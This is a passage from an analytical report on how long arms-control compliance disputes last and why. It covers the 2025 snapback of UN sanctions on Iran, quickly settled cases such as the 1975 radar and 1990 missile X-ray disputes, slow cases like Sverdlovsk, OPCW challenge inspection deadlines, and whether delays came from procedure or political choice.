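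Restoring the sanctions also offered little economic pressure. American sanctions had already ended nearly all the trade that the deal was supposed to allow, as Davenport explained in Just Security's *What You Need to Know About Iran Sanctions Snap Back*. Iran cared more about its standing, and wanted the Council to close its nuclear file and treat it as a normal member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The E3 could threaten to prevent that as long as snapback remained available, but using it would end the threat.

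Iran could keep enriching uranium while the E3 put off carrying out their threat to restore sanctions. The E3 also let some UN restrictions lapse, including the arms embargo in 2020 and limits on missiles in 2023. Earlier sanctions might have led Iran to cut off inspectors or enrich faster, so it is hard to say that acting in 2020 would have worked better. The case for waiting was much weaker after August 2022, when talks to revive the nuclear deal had failed and Iran's breakout time was down to weeks.

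### Why they acted in August 2025

Resolution 2231 was due to expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect. Snapback would expire with it, and the Council would stop considering Iran's nuclear programme. After that, Russia or China could veto any new sanctions. The E3 had delayed using snapback partly to preserve it as a threat, but they would lose that threat if they waited past the expiry date.

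Their practical deadline was earlier because Russia would take over the Council's presidency on 1 October, and the 2020 episode had shown that a president could influence how the Council handled a disputed notification. If they notified the Council on 31 August, the 30-day period would finish by the end of September. The E3 had warned Iran that they would act by the end of August, and Security Council Report linked that date to the Russian presidency.

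In July and August the E3 also offered to extend snapback for a limited time if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. Diplomats met in Geneva on 25 August but did not agree on the terms, according to *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran* (Davenport, 2025). Three days later the E3's UN envoys delivered the notification in *Lettre datée du 28 août 2025, adressée au Secrétaire général* (Beutin, Dharmadhikari and Woodward, 2025).

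### The last 30 days

South Korea, which held the Security Council presidency in September, put forward the required resolution to continue the relief. On 19 September four countries voted for it, nine voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The resolution needed nine votes in favour, so Britain and France did not need their vetoes. If the same nine countries had been voting to impose new sanctions, they would have had just enough votes, but either Russia or China could have vetoed the measure.

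Russia and China then proposed extending Resolution 2231 for six months, but the Council rejected this on 26 September by the same margin, 4 to 9 with 2 abstentions (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*). Russia argued that Iran had made serious progress on the E3's conditions, citing the inspection arrangement Iran had reached with the IAEA in Cairo and its willingness to talk to Washington. France replied that Iran still would not say where about 450 kg of enriched uranium was, and had offered only "intermediate options" on negotiations. Other opponents objected that the extension required nothing definite of Iran.

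The sanctions took effect at 00:00 GMT on 28 September. It was still the evening of the 27th in New York, so accounts give either date.

### Whether the sanctions really returned

Russia, China and Iran maintain that the UN sanctions did not snap back. The Russian representative said on 26 September, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback." The three countries dispute the E3's right to notify the Security Council and the steps the E3 took beforehand, and they cite the expiry of Resolution 2231.

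Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, argued that the E3 had forfeited their status as participants through "flagrant violations" of the deal. They had not delivered the promised trade after the American withdrawal, and they had kept sanctions that they were due to lift in 2023. The E3's position only partly resembles that of the United States in 2020, because the United States had formally left the deal and the E3 never did. The deal also allows a participant to suspend its commitments if the dispute mechanism fails to resolve its complaint. That could justify keeping the sanctions in 2023, if the E3 had used the mechanism properly.

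Iran has a stronger case on whether the dispute mechanism was followed. The Iranian Foreign Ministry (2025) said the notification contravened the mechanism, and the Russian Foreign Ministry (2025) said the letter could not count as a notification. Borrell had extended the timeline without setting an end date and would not say whether the clock had started. The record also contains no Advisory Board opinion. In a letter to Borrell's successor, Kaja Kallas, Iran (2025) called the EU's account of these years "a selective narrative".

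Britain replied that Resolution 2231 requires only a notification from a participant that believes there is significant non-performance. The text supports this, because the resolution only "encourages" participants to use the deal's procedures first, while its binding paragraphs count the 30 days from the notification. The deal also calls for a description of the accuser's good-faith efforts to exhaust the mechanism, and the E3 gave one that went back to January 2020. Iran can fairly complain that the mechanism was never followed as written, but all participants had agreed to extend it, and five years of meetings gave Iran ample opportunity to settle.

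The expiry argument depends on the others. Resolution 2231 was due to end on 18 October 2025, but paragraph 9 cancels that ending if snapback has already restored the earlier resolutions. The sanctions therefore remained in force after that date if the notification was valid, and had never returned if it was not. In a later letter, the E3 (2025) rejected the claims as having "no legal basis" and said that they had followed the procedure "to the letter".

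China argued more broadly that the United States caused the crisis by leaving a deal that Iran was keeping, and that this left Iran "with no choice" but to cut back its compliance. This is a serious argument that blaming Iran alone is unfair, but Resolution 2231 does not make snapback depend on who started the dispute.

No court has ruled on any of this. The UN's permanent staff, the Secretariat, sided with the E3 in practice by treating the sanctions as back in force from 27 September and putting the sanctions list back online. Russia called the Secretariat's position "erroneous and unlawful".

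### Sanctions without a working committee

Snapback restored the nuclear sanctions of 2006, the order to stop enriching uranium, and bans on most arms deals with Iran and on help for its missile programme. The Council depends on governments to apply these measures. Within two days, the EU brought back its own suspended sanctions, including a ban on Iranian crude oil, but Russia and China deny that the UN measures are in force.

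Snapback also revived a sanctions committee (the 1737 Committee) and a panel of experts to investigate violations, but neither has been able to work normally. The committee needs a chair, and the Council had not agreed on one by September 2026. Russia and China rejected eight candidates for the panel in April, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026).

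The Council could still meet on the subject, because permanent members cannot veto its agenda. Members voted 11 to 2 to hold meetings in both March and June 2026, over Russian and Chinese objections. At the June meeting, Liberia suggested that the Secretariat report on the sanctions until the committee could function, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*.

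On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed a US proposal to extend the panel's mandate for a year. Eleven Council members voted for it. Neither Russia nor China could block the snapback that restored the sanctions, but renewing the panel required an ordinary resolution. Britain insisted that the sanctions "remain fully in force" without the panel. That may be right in law, but the Council no longer has independent investigators to report which countries are applying them. Britain said that Russia was receiving Iranian-designed Shahed drones for its war in Ukraine, a trade that the restored sanctions prohibit.

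Iran did not give the E3 what they had asked for. The approaching deadline probably helped produce the Cairo arrangement, but it ended after the sanctions returned. Iran did not appear to be enriching uranium in September 2025, but Davenport attributed the pause to bomb damage, so Iran was not obeying the restored order to stop. By September 2026, Iran had not carried out its threat to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA's Board was still holding it to its safeguards agreement.

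The effect of the sanctions is hard to separate from that of the fighting, because Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main enrichment plants three months before the sanctions returned, and a second war began five months after. The 2015 settlement has ended without a replacement, and the dispute that the E3 formally opened in January 2020 was still unresolved 80 months later.

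## Have other disputes been settled faster?

Some disputes have ended far faster than the main four. The Krasnoyarsk and 9M729 disputes each took more than six years, but in 1975 the United States and the Soviet Union closed a complaint about air-defence radars in less than three months. In 1990 they took about 30 days to settle a dispute over X-raying missile containers. The IAEA found North Korea in non-compliance in 1993, 51 days after demanding a special inspection, and in 2013 governments agreed on a plan to disarm Syria of chemical weapons 37 days after a sarin attack. However, the Soviet Union gave up little in the 1975 and 1990 disputes, and the quick decisions on North Korea and Syria left much of each problem unresolved.

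The table gives the same six dates for these cases and for two slow ones, a secret Syrian reactor and an anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk.

| Case | Start of violation | First evidence | First charge | Finding | Response | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet air-defence radars | 1973 or earlier | 1973 | February 1975 | None | None | April 1975, activity stopped |
| Missile X-rays | 1 March 1990 | Same day | Same day | 9 March 1990 | None | End of March 1990, new procedures |
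| North Korean plutonium | Before 1992 | 1992 | By February 1993 | April 1993 | June 1994, IAEA cuts technical aid | October 1994, new settlement |
| Syrian sarin attack | 21 August 2013 | Same day | August 2013 | 30 August 2013, by the United States | None | 27 September 2013, new settlement |
| Syrian reactor | About 2001 | By spring 2007 | April 2008 | June 2011 | September 2007, Israeli air strike | Still open in 2024 |
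| Sverdlovsk anthrax | 1979 or earlier | 1979 | March 1980 | January 1984, by the United States | None | May 1992, admission only |

### Complaints that ended within weeks

The ABM Treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union from testing ordinary air-defence equipment "in an ABM mode", meaning against long-range ballistic missiles. Without that rule, either country could have turned its anti-aircraft network into a missile defence. During Soviet missile tests in 1973, American intelligence picked up a signal that resembled that of the radar used with the SA-5, an anti-aircraft system. According to a Pentagon account that Connor forwarded to President Gerald Ford's national security adviser (*SALT Compliance*, 1976), analysts had linked the signal to missiles in flight by April 1974 and were reasonably confident by early 1975 that it came from an SA-5 radar.

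The United States complained in the Standing Consultative Commission in February 1975. At the next session, Soviet officials replied that they had used the radar only to take measurements at a test range, which the treaty allowed. By then, American sensors had not detected the signal since late February. In late April the Americans offered to close the matter, and the Soviets agreed. Neither side conceded the argument about what the radar had been used for.

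The talks took less than three months, but the Americans had waited 14 to 25 months after the first signal to start them. Sidney Graybeal, the American commissioner at the time, defended the delay in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). He thought a government should have its facts right before making a formal complaint.

The settlement came early in any possible breakout. The State Department judged that the Soviet Union would have needed much more testing, and visible changes to other parts of the SA-5, to make it a missile defence. But Soviet engineers may have stopped testing because they had finished their measurements. Critics also doubted that the restraint lasted. The Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* claimed that from the Carter years onward the Soviet Union repeatedly tested air-defence missiles in an ABM mode. Closing the complaint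 had not settled what that phrase meant, and the two governments later had to define it in an agreed statement, which FAS's *Standing Consultative Commission* reproduces.

The X-ray dispute took place at Votkinsk, a Soviet missile factory where American inspectors lived beside the gate under the INF Treaty. They were checking that the factory was not shipping banned SS-20 missiles disguised as SS-25s, a similar long-range missile that the treaty allowed. The United States had built an X-ray machine, CargoScan, to tell the two apart without opening their containers.

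On 1 March 1990 the inspectors asked to scan a missile with the X-ray machine as it left the factory. Soviet officials refused because they did not accept that the machine was ready, according to the inspection agency's history, published by the Federation of American Scientists. They had raised concerns about X-ray safety and the storage of the tapes. They also feared that the machine would photograph more of the missile than the measurements required, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (1990).

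The two sides agreed to park the railcar in a building where the Americans could watch it. On 9 March the Soviets took it away and sent out two more missiles without X-rays. The inspectors measured these by hand and looked inside the first missile's canister. Secretary of State James Baker protested to Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze, and both governments sent experts to the factory. After five days they had agreed on changes to the procedures, and the machine was working by the end of the month. Lifflander (2015) remembered the quarrel as a rare low point in carrying out the treaty.

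Inspectors were present at Votkinsk when the Soviets refused the scan, so there was no detection lag, and both sides agreed on what had happened. A different complaint that month was harder to settle. East Germany turned out to have 24 Soviet SS-23 missiles, a type the treaty banned. Moscow said it had handed them over before the treaty took effect, but the State Department did not accept that explanation. Experts could fix the X-ray procedures in five days, but they could not settle the date of the missile transfer the same way.

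A government can also end a dispute quickly by accepting what the other side has done. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) describes an example from the START treaty, which banned adding warheads to an existing type of missile. In 2007, Russia tested its single-warhead Topol-M missile with several warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24. By December, the United States and Russia had agreed to tell the missiles apart by a red box on the RS-24's canister.

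The United States never formally complained about the RS-24 missile. Podvig and Woolf thought it would normally count as a violation, perhaps a militarily significant one, because it let Russia deploy hundreds more warheads than it otherwise could have. A record of dispute lengths would count this case as a success, even though Russia kept the missile.

### Quick decisions on North Korea and Syria

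North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not let inspectors check its nuclear material until 1992. The inspectors' samples suggested it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. The IAEA asked to see two sites that seemed to hold waste from the separation, and North Korea refused. On 9 February 1993 the agency's director general, Hans Blix, demanded a special inspection, which a safeguards agreement allows when routine inspections are not enough.

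On 25 February 1993 the Board called access "essential and urgent", according to a United Nations summary. North Korea announced on 12 March that it would leave the treaty, and the Board repeated its demand for access on 18 March. In the IAEA's *Resolution adopted by the Board on 1 April 1993* (1993), the Board noted that it had received no positive response by the end of March and found North Korea in non-compliance. It referred the case to the Security Council the same day.

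The Board could decide quickly because North Korea's refusal was enough for a finding. The Board did not have to work out how much plutonium was missing or when North Korea had made it. In the second Iranian case, the agency spent years asking Iran to explain old traces of uranium.

The Security Council also acted quickly, but its resolution of 11 May, which cited North Korea's withdrawal letter, imposed no sanctions (UN Security Council, 1993). Blix was still negotiating a week after the finding, when he offered to protect any military secrets at the two sites, according to the IAEA.

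North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect, WISE International reported. But the special inspection never took place. On 21 March 1994 the Board found North Korea "in further noncompliance" for blocking other inspections, according to *Completion of inspections urged*. The dispute ended that October, 20 months after Blix's demand, with a settlement called the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors.

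The freeze lasted about eight years, a substantial gain for a dispute that began with a finding that took 51 days. But the finding was only one step toward the freeze. American officials came close to seeking sanctions and considered military action before they got the settlement. The Agreed Framework collapsed in 2002, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. It tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006, 13 and a half years after the finding.

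The 2013 dispute over Syria's chemical weapons was settled faster still. On 21 August, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus. Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans possessing them, but it belonged to the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans using them in war. The United States blamed the Syrian government in a formal assessment on 30 August and threatened air strikes.

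Russia, Syria's main ally, then proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons. American and Russian diplomats agreed on a plan on 14 September. On 27 September the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention, adopted a timetable for destroying the weapons, and the Security Council made the plan binding in Resolution 2118. Syria joined the convention the following month. Earlier allegations of chemical attacks had reached the United Nations in March, so the dispute had lasted about six months.

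Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the last of them left the country in June 2014. Air strikes could hardly have removed as much. But an OPCW team began checking the declaration in 2014 and kept finding gaps in it for more than a decade. In April 2017 a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people, and investigators from the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible.

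Governments disposed of most of Syria's known stockpile in ten months by accepting a declaration that they could not yet check. Insisting on a complete declaration first would have left 1,300 tonnes of chemicals in a country at war while they argued. The quick settlement was probably the better choice, even though Syria kept or rebuilt some of its ability to make sarin.

### A reactor and an anthrax outbreak

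One of the slower disputes also involved the Syrian government. On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building near Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. In April 2008 American officials said it had been a nearly finished nuclear reactor, built with North Korean help. Syria, which had cleared the ruins by then, claimed the site was an ordinary military one.

IAEA inspectors visited in June 2008 and found uranium particles, but Syria would not let them return. In May 2011 the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. The Board found Syria in non-compliance on 9 June by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions. The vote came 45 months after the air strike and about 37 months after the agency received the American evidence. The Security Council took no action.

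The Board ruled on North Korea in 51 days but took three years to rule on Syria under the same statute. Israel destroyed the Syrian building without waiting for a ruling, about six months after its agents reportedly obtained photographs of the inside. The destruction made the evidence harder to assess and the matter less urgent. The agency also never demanded a special inspection in Syria, so the Board had no refusal to rule on.

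The Sverdlovsk dispute lasted much longer. In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 64 people in the city, which had a military biological laboratory. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. When the United States raised the outbreak in March 1980, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. They stuck to that explanation for years, and some American scientists believed it.

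In May 1992 President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, admitted that the military had caused it. The admission came 146 months after the American charge, and only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Russia agreed that September to let American and British experts visit suspected sites, but the visits ended within a few years. The admission settled the cause of the 1979 outbreak but not the question of Russia's compliance, and the United States has continued to accuse Russia of running an offensive biological programme.

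### Challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention has much stricter deadlines than the other agreements. Any member can demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory, including at undeclared sites, and the accused country has no right to refuse.

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The OPCW's Executive Council may block the request | 12 hours after receiving it |
| The OPCW names the site to the accused country | At least 12 hours before inspectors arrive in the country |
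| The accused country brings inspectors to the edge of the site | 36 hours after they arrive |
| It gives them access to an undeclared site | 108 hours after they arrive |
| Inspectors finish | 84 hours after they get access, unless the country agrees to more |
| The OPCW issues its final report | 30 days after the inspection |

If the OPCW gives the minimum notice and everyone else uses all the time allowed, inspectors finish eight and a half days after the accused country learns which site they will inspect. The final report follows within about six weeks of that notice. The accused country can cover sensitive equipment and negotiate over which rooms inspectors enter, but it must make every reasonable effort to show that it is complying.

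No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, partly because inspectors might find nothing. A country might move small amounts of a chemical in the four or five days before inspectors get in, and could then claim that the inspection had cleared it. The accuser might also expose its intelligence sources by naming the right building, or face a retaliatory request to inspect one of its own laboratories. After more than 25 years without a request, the first one would be a far more serious accusation than the drafters intended.

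*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) gives another reason: governments don't use these inspections against a violator with a great-power patron. The patron could not easily stop the inspection, since blocking a request takes 31 of the Executive Council's 41 votes. But a patron with a permanent seat on the Security Council could veto any penalty afterwards, so the accuser would take the risks of an inspection with little hope of a response.

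Members can also use milder procedures, such as putting written questions to each other or asking the OPCW for technical help, as Britain did in 2018 after the nerve agent poisoning in Salisbury. In Syria, the 2013 decisions gave inspectors special access, so no government had to request a challenge inspection. These alternatives may have settled some doubts quietly, but they make it easier to avoid challenge inspections, which have strict deadlines.

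The deadlines therefore show how quickly governments promised to act, but nobody knows how quickly they would act. If a country broke the rules by shutting inspectors out, a quick finding would be easier, as in North Korea, but the inspectors still would not know what was inside.

### Are the famous disputes typical?

People remember Krasnoyarsk and the 9M729 partly because those disputes lasted so long, so a better sample would include every complaint made under an agreement. The 1979 Senate hearing comes close to providing one for the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), which produced the ABM Treaty and a temporary agreement limiting offensive missiles. Graybeal listed eight American complaints and five Soviet ones. Seven of the 13 have reasonably clear start and end dates.

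| Complaint | Accused | Raised | Ended | Approximate months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing air-defence radars against missiles | Soviet Union | February 1975 | April 1975 | 2 |
| Hiding weapons work from satellites | Soviet Union | Early 1975 | April 1975 | 2 |
| Dismantling old launchers late | Soviet Union | Early 1976 | June 1976 | 3 |
| Leaving abandoned missile silos intact | United States | Early 1975 | Mid-1975 | 5 |
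| Building new silos | Soviet Union | June 1973 | Early 1977 | 43 |
| Deploying a larger missile, the SS-19 | Soviet Union | Early 1975 | June 1979 | 52 |
| Covering missile silos with shelters | United States | 1973 | May 1979 | 70 |

The median dispute took 5 months to resolve, but three long disputes raise the mean to 25 months. In the longest, the United States put shelters over Minuteman missile silos during construction work, and the Soviet Union complained that they hid the silos from its satellites. The United States shrank the shelters by almost half in 1977 but did not stop using them until 1979.

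These figures also show why long disputes can seem typical. Most of the complaints ended within half a year, but the three longest disputes account for 165 of the 177 months in the table. A month picked at random therefore has a 93% chance of falling in one of those three, an effect statisticians call length-biased sampling. It affects newspaper readers as well as historians, because a six-year dispute has many more chances to make the news.

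The short complaints were also easier to settle. Most concerned practices that the accused could explain or easily stop. Graybeal knew of only one clear Soviet violation among them, the late dismantling of old missile launchers, and Soviet officials admitted it before the Americans could raise it. The State Department said the Soviet Union then met its new June deadline, but a newspaper column that the committee's chairman read out claimed it had not finished until October. By contrast, the Soviet Union would have had to abandon a new missile to satisfy the United States over the SS-19. It kept the missile, and the two countries agreed in their next treaty on a definition that allowed it.

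No published dataset appears to measure how long compliance disputes last across agreements. The closest may be the Alva Myrdal Centre's database in Uppsala, Sweden, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues used. It covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015 and records features such as who carries out inspections, which do not show how long disputes lasted. Podvig and Woolf called their three cases illustrative and warned that they had left out complaints by Moscow.

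A researcher building such a dataset would struggle to find the short disputes. The Standing Consultative Commission met in private, and much of the SALT I record became public only because senators wanted it while considering the next treaty. Governments may have settled many other complaints without announcing them. A dataset would also miss violations that nobody detected, which could have lasted the longest.

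These few cases show that governments sometimes settle complaints in weeks, even in a commission with no power to issue rulings. But nobody knows how many complaints there have been, so we can't use these cases to estimate how likely the next dispute is to be short.

The disputes most relevant to a serious breakout are those over programmes that the accused state valued and had built or kept in secret. Among the cases here, these usually lasted years. North Korea reached a settlement in 20 months, but the settlement later collapsed. Syria agreed much more quickly to give up its chemical weapons, while the United States was threatening to bomb it.

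## Was the delay due to procedure or to choice?

Governments chose most of the delay. The four disputes took about 360 months in total, of which the rules required only about 8. Governments had different reasons for waiting in each case, and it is uncertain whether they would wait as long if a violation were more dangerous.

### How long each stage took

The table gives the approximate months spent in each stage, with separate rows for Iran's two rounds of noncompliance findings. The last column shows the waiting periods fixed by the rules.

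| Dispute | Detection | Assessment before a charge | Consultation before a finding | Finding to response | Response to resolution | Fixed waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | 12–48 | 0–3 | 16–19 | No direct response | 55, counted from the finding | 0 |
| 9M729 missile | Unclear, perhaps 0 | 60 | 14 | 41 | 20 | 6 |
| Iran, first round | 144 | 10 | 27 | 15 | 103 | 0 |
| Iran, second round | Over 180 | 9 | 67 | None by September 2026 | Open | 0 |
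| Iran deal, 2020–2025 | 0 | 6 | 67 | 1 | Open | 2 |

Some entries depend on which date one accepts. Construction of the radar may have begun around 1979, but *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) dates only the decision to build it to that year. It reports that American analysts thought construction began in 1981 or 1982, which would make the detection lag much shorter. It also puts the first American complaint a few months after the sighting, whereas the State Department dated the complaint to the same month as the sighting, so the table allows up to three months. For the Iran deal, the table treats Britain, France and Germany's (the E3's) notification to the Security Council as the finding.

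The radar dispute counts as resolved from the date Gorbachev promised to dismantle the station, but the building was still standing when the Soviet Union dissolved. In April 1992 the United States agreed in principle to let Russia turn it into a furniture factory. Koch and colleagues cite press reports from February 1993, 115 months after the radar was first sighted, that the receiver building had been reduced from 19 storeys to five.

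No single stage was slow in every dispute. The United States raised the Soviet radar with Moscow within a few months of seeing it, but took about five years to accuse Russia over the missile. Consultation took 67 months in each of the two later Iranian cases, but these ran in parallel and the E3 were prominent in both, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

### What the rules required

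The INF Treaty required six months' notice of withdrawal, and the Iran deal's procedure for restoring sanctions could take up to 65 days. These were the only substantial fixed waits, and they total about 8 months.

The 360-month total covers five periods: the radar dispute up to the Soviet promise, the missile dispute from the first charge to the end of the treaty, Iran's first round up to the first UN sanctions, Iran's second round up to the referral, and the Iran deal dispute from the E3's complaint to the return of sanctions. The rules required about 2% of that time.

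Meeting schedules added a little more delay. The commission that discussed the radar met twice a year, and the IAEA's Board usually meets five times a year, so a government that missed one meeting might wait months for the next. But governments could also talk outside these meetings. The INF Treaty's own commission met for five days in the whole dispute over the missile, while the State Department's *Russia's Violation of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) counted more than 30 times that the United States had raised the missile with Russia since 2013, or about once every two months.

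More frequent commission meetings would probably not have settled the radar dispute either. Koch and colleagues called those talks "largely pro forma" because neither delegation had authority to depart from its government's policy. From 1985, ministers and presidents gradually took over the dispute. In September 1988, American and Soviet experts failed to agree on what to dismantle. Nitze and Timbie thought the same experts might succeed a week later if Shultz and Shevardnadze first gave them guidance.

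The rules did contribute to the delay. The two American-Soviet treaties and the IAEA's statute set no deadline for making a finding or responding to one. The E3 could extend their talks with Iran indefinitely, and they went to the Security Council only when their power to restore sanctions was about to expire. A deadline can therefore speed up enforcement if the accuser loses something by missing it.

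### Denial, secret evidence and countercharges

An accused government can deny a charge for years if denial has few consequences. According to Russian commentators cited by Koch and colleagues, Soviet leaders expected the United States to find the radar quickly but accept it as a minor technical violation. Koch and colleagues found no evidence that senior American officials ever considered economic sanctions.

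Reagan responded to Soviet violations in general, but none of his measures was aimed at the radar. In May 1986 he stopped observing the limits of SALT II, a 1979 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that the United States had never ratified, and sped up work on an advanced cruise missile. But he said the United States would not deploy more strategic missile warheads than the Soviet Union unless the threat changed significantly.

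Russia also faced little penalty at first for denying the charge about the 9M729. The State Department said that Russia denied the missile's existence for more than four years, and the first economic measures came 41 months after the American finding. Penalties did not end these disputes quickly, though. Iran held out for 103 months after the first UN sanctions, and Russia kept its missile. Light early penalties help explain why accused governments did not give in, but not why the accusers took so long to impose heavier ones.

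Accusers were slow partly because their evidence was secret. Podvig and Woolf noted that the United States shared its evidence about the 9M729 with some NATO allies. Its case depended on showing that Russia had tested the same missile from fixed and mobile launchers, but it never released proof of this. *The Enduring Complexity of Compliance Disputes* (Stefanovich, 2020) reports that Russian officials maintain they did not receive solid evidence in private either. The United States also held evidence about the Syrian reactor for about a year before making a public accusation.

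But sharing the facts does not guarantee a quick settlement. The dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar lasted 74 months, even though both governments knew where the radar stood and which way it faced. Podvig and Woolf add that Soviet representatives had to concede in the commission that it would be poor at tracking objects in space, its supposed purpose.

Countercharges probably delayed the settlement over the Krasnoyarsk radar more than they delayed the finding. The United States reached its firm finding eight months before October 1985, when Soviet officials first offered to stop building the radar if the United States stopped work on its radars in Greenland and England. Soviet officials continued to make such offers until at least 1988, and they made their unconditional promise only after several had failed.

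Russia had made some of its countercharges in the missile dispute long before the United States accused it over the 9M729. Stefanovich points out that it complained about American target missiles in 1999 and armed drones in the early 2000s. The treaty's commission did not meet from 2003 to 2016, so Russia lost the usual place to pursue these complaints. The complaint about launchers in Romania looks more like a reply to the American finding, because NTI (2019) dates it to July 2014, the same month as the finding.

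A government whose own complaints go unanswered has less reason to help with the other side's. *UNIDIR Paper on the History of US-Russian Arms Control Compliance*, from the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH, suggests that this contributed to the INF Treaty's collapse. Unanswered complaints may well have made Russian officials less cooperative, but answering Russia's complaints about drones and target missiles would not have removed its military reasons for wanting the 9M729.

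### Negotiations worth protecting

Accusers sometimes held back to protect another negotiation. Critics of the Obama administration suspected that it had kept quiet about the Russian missile so that the Senate would approve New START. According to ExchangeMonitor (2014), Brian McKeon, an Obama nominee for a senior Pentagon post, testified that intelligence agencies flagged a possible violation in mid-September 2010. He said the administration told two Senate committees a day before one of them voted on New START. Press accounts had Congress first hearing about a year later.

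The Senate approved New START that December, so the wish to protect the treaty can explain only about three months of the delay after the agencies raised the issue. The United States waited another 29 months before approaching Russia. Uncertainty about the missile explains more of the earlier delay. According to the Congressional Research Service, Rose Gottemoeller, the State Department's senior arms control official, testified in 2015 that the United States had seen the tests in 2008 but did not know until later in the series that the missile was ground-launched.

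Uncertainty is a weaker excuse for the later delay. The Daily Beast (2013) reported that Gottemoeller and a Pentagon official told senators in a closed hearing on 27 November 2012 that Russia had violated the treaty. The public finding came 20 months later. RIA Novosti's summary of the Daily Beast report, *US Knew Russia Violated Nuclear Treaty* (2013), said officials feared disclosure could endanger future arms reduction agreements.

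The E3 made a similar choice over Iran. In March 2021 they dropped a planned resolution at the IAEA, partly in the hope of reviving the nuclear deal. Talks began the next month and lasted 16 months. The talks account for about a quarter of the time between the E3's complaint and the return of sanctions, but they cannot explain the three years after they ended.

The Soviet Union wanted the START treaty badly enough for the United States to use it as leverage. According to New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, American officials told Moscow that "it will be impossible to conclude any future agreements" on long-range or space weapons until the Soviets corrected the radar violation.

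The United States did not apply this policy consistently. In March 1987 Reagan called compliance with past agreements "an essential prerequisite" for new ones, but he signed the INF Treaty nine months later. By 1990, after the Soviet promise, George H. W. Bush was willing to sign START before the radar was gone, if the Soviet Union accepted American terms for dismantling it and made reasonable progress. Koch and colleagues describe the American approach to such linkage as "very elastic".

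### The need to bring allies along

Allies delayed enforcement mainly when the accuser needed their votes. American teams visited NATO and East Asian governments to build opposition to Soviet missile defence violations, and in 1985 the State and Defense Departments published a brochure on them. NATO allies agreed that the Soviet radar was illegal but doubted that it was part of a nationwide defence. Koch and colleagues concluded that the allies' views had little or no effect on the outcome. In the missile dispute, the United States briefed NATO in January 2014, only six months before its finding.

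By contrast, the United States needed a majority on the IAEA's Board to find Iran in noncompliance. The Europeans preferred to negotiate in 2003, and the Board took another 22 months to rule on evidence it already had. In August 2020 the E3 likewise refused to recognise the American attempt to restore UN sanctions.

Koch and colleagues argue that agreements between two countries are generally easier to enforce than those with many members. The Iranian disputes fit that view, but only one of Koch and colleagues' four cases was purely bilateral, and it was also the only success among them. The dispute over the 9M729 was almost entirely between two governments and ended with the loss of the treaty. Having fewer parties removes one source of delay, but it does not make an accused country give up a weapon it wants.

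### Political commitment and the UNIDIR study

In a study for UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, Podvig and Woolf concluded that the "primary factor" in settling compliance disputes is how committed the parties are to arms control as a way of dealing with their security problems. They thought that a working commission, detailed treaty terms and an agreed set of facts could give leaders more options, but that leaders must still want to use them.

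Their three cases support this conclusion because the procedures were so similar. Each treaty had a commission that could discuss a complaint but not rule on it. The United States and Russia quickly found a way to accept the RS-24 missile, the Soviet Union eventually gave up the radar, and the INF Treaty collapsed over the 9M729. Under the same treaty, the two governments had settled the dispute over X-raying missiles in about 30 days.

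It would be circular to infer commitment only from a successful settlement, but there is some independent evidence. Two years before their promise, Soviet officials were considering giving up the radar's equipment to keep the United States in the ABM Treaty. By contrast, the Congressional Research Service reports that in 2007 Russia's Sergei Ivanov told the American defence secretary, Robert Gates, that Russia wanted to leave the INF Treaty. He wanted missiles to counter those of Iran, Pakistan and China.

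Stefanovich accepts the study's main conclusions but objects that leaving the treaty was never official Russian policy. He also points out that either side can become less committed to a treaty. The Soviet Union gave up its radar largely to keep the United States in the ABM Treaty, and the United States left that treaty in 2002. The withdrawal was legal, but it gave Russian leaders a reason to doubt that a similar concession would be rewarded.

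However, a government's commitment to arms control does not reliably predict how quickly a dispute will be resolved. Gorbachev wanted arms control but still took 54 months after coming to power to give up the radar unconditionally. The E3's commitment to the Iran deal slowed enforcement, because they expected that restoring sanctions would destroy the agreement they were trying to save. An accuser that values an agreement may work harder for a settlement but take longer to punish a violation. The UNIDIR study does not address this problem because it covers only American disputes with the Soviet Union and Russia.

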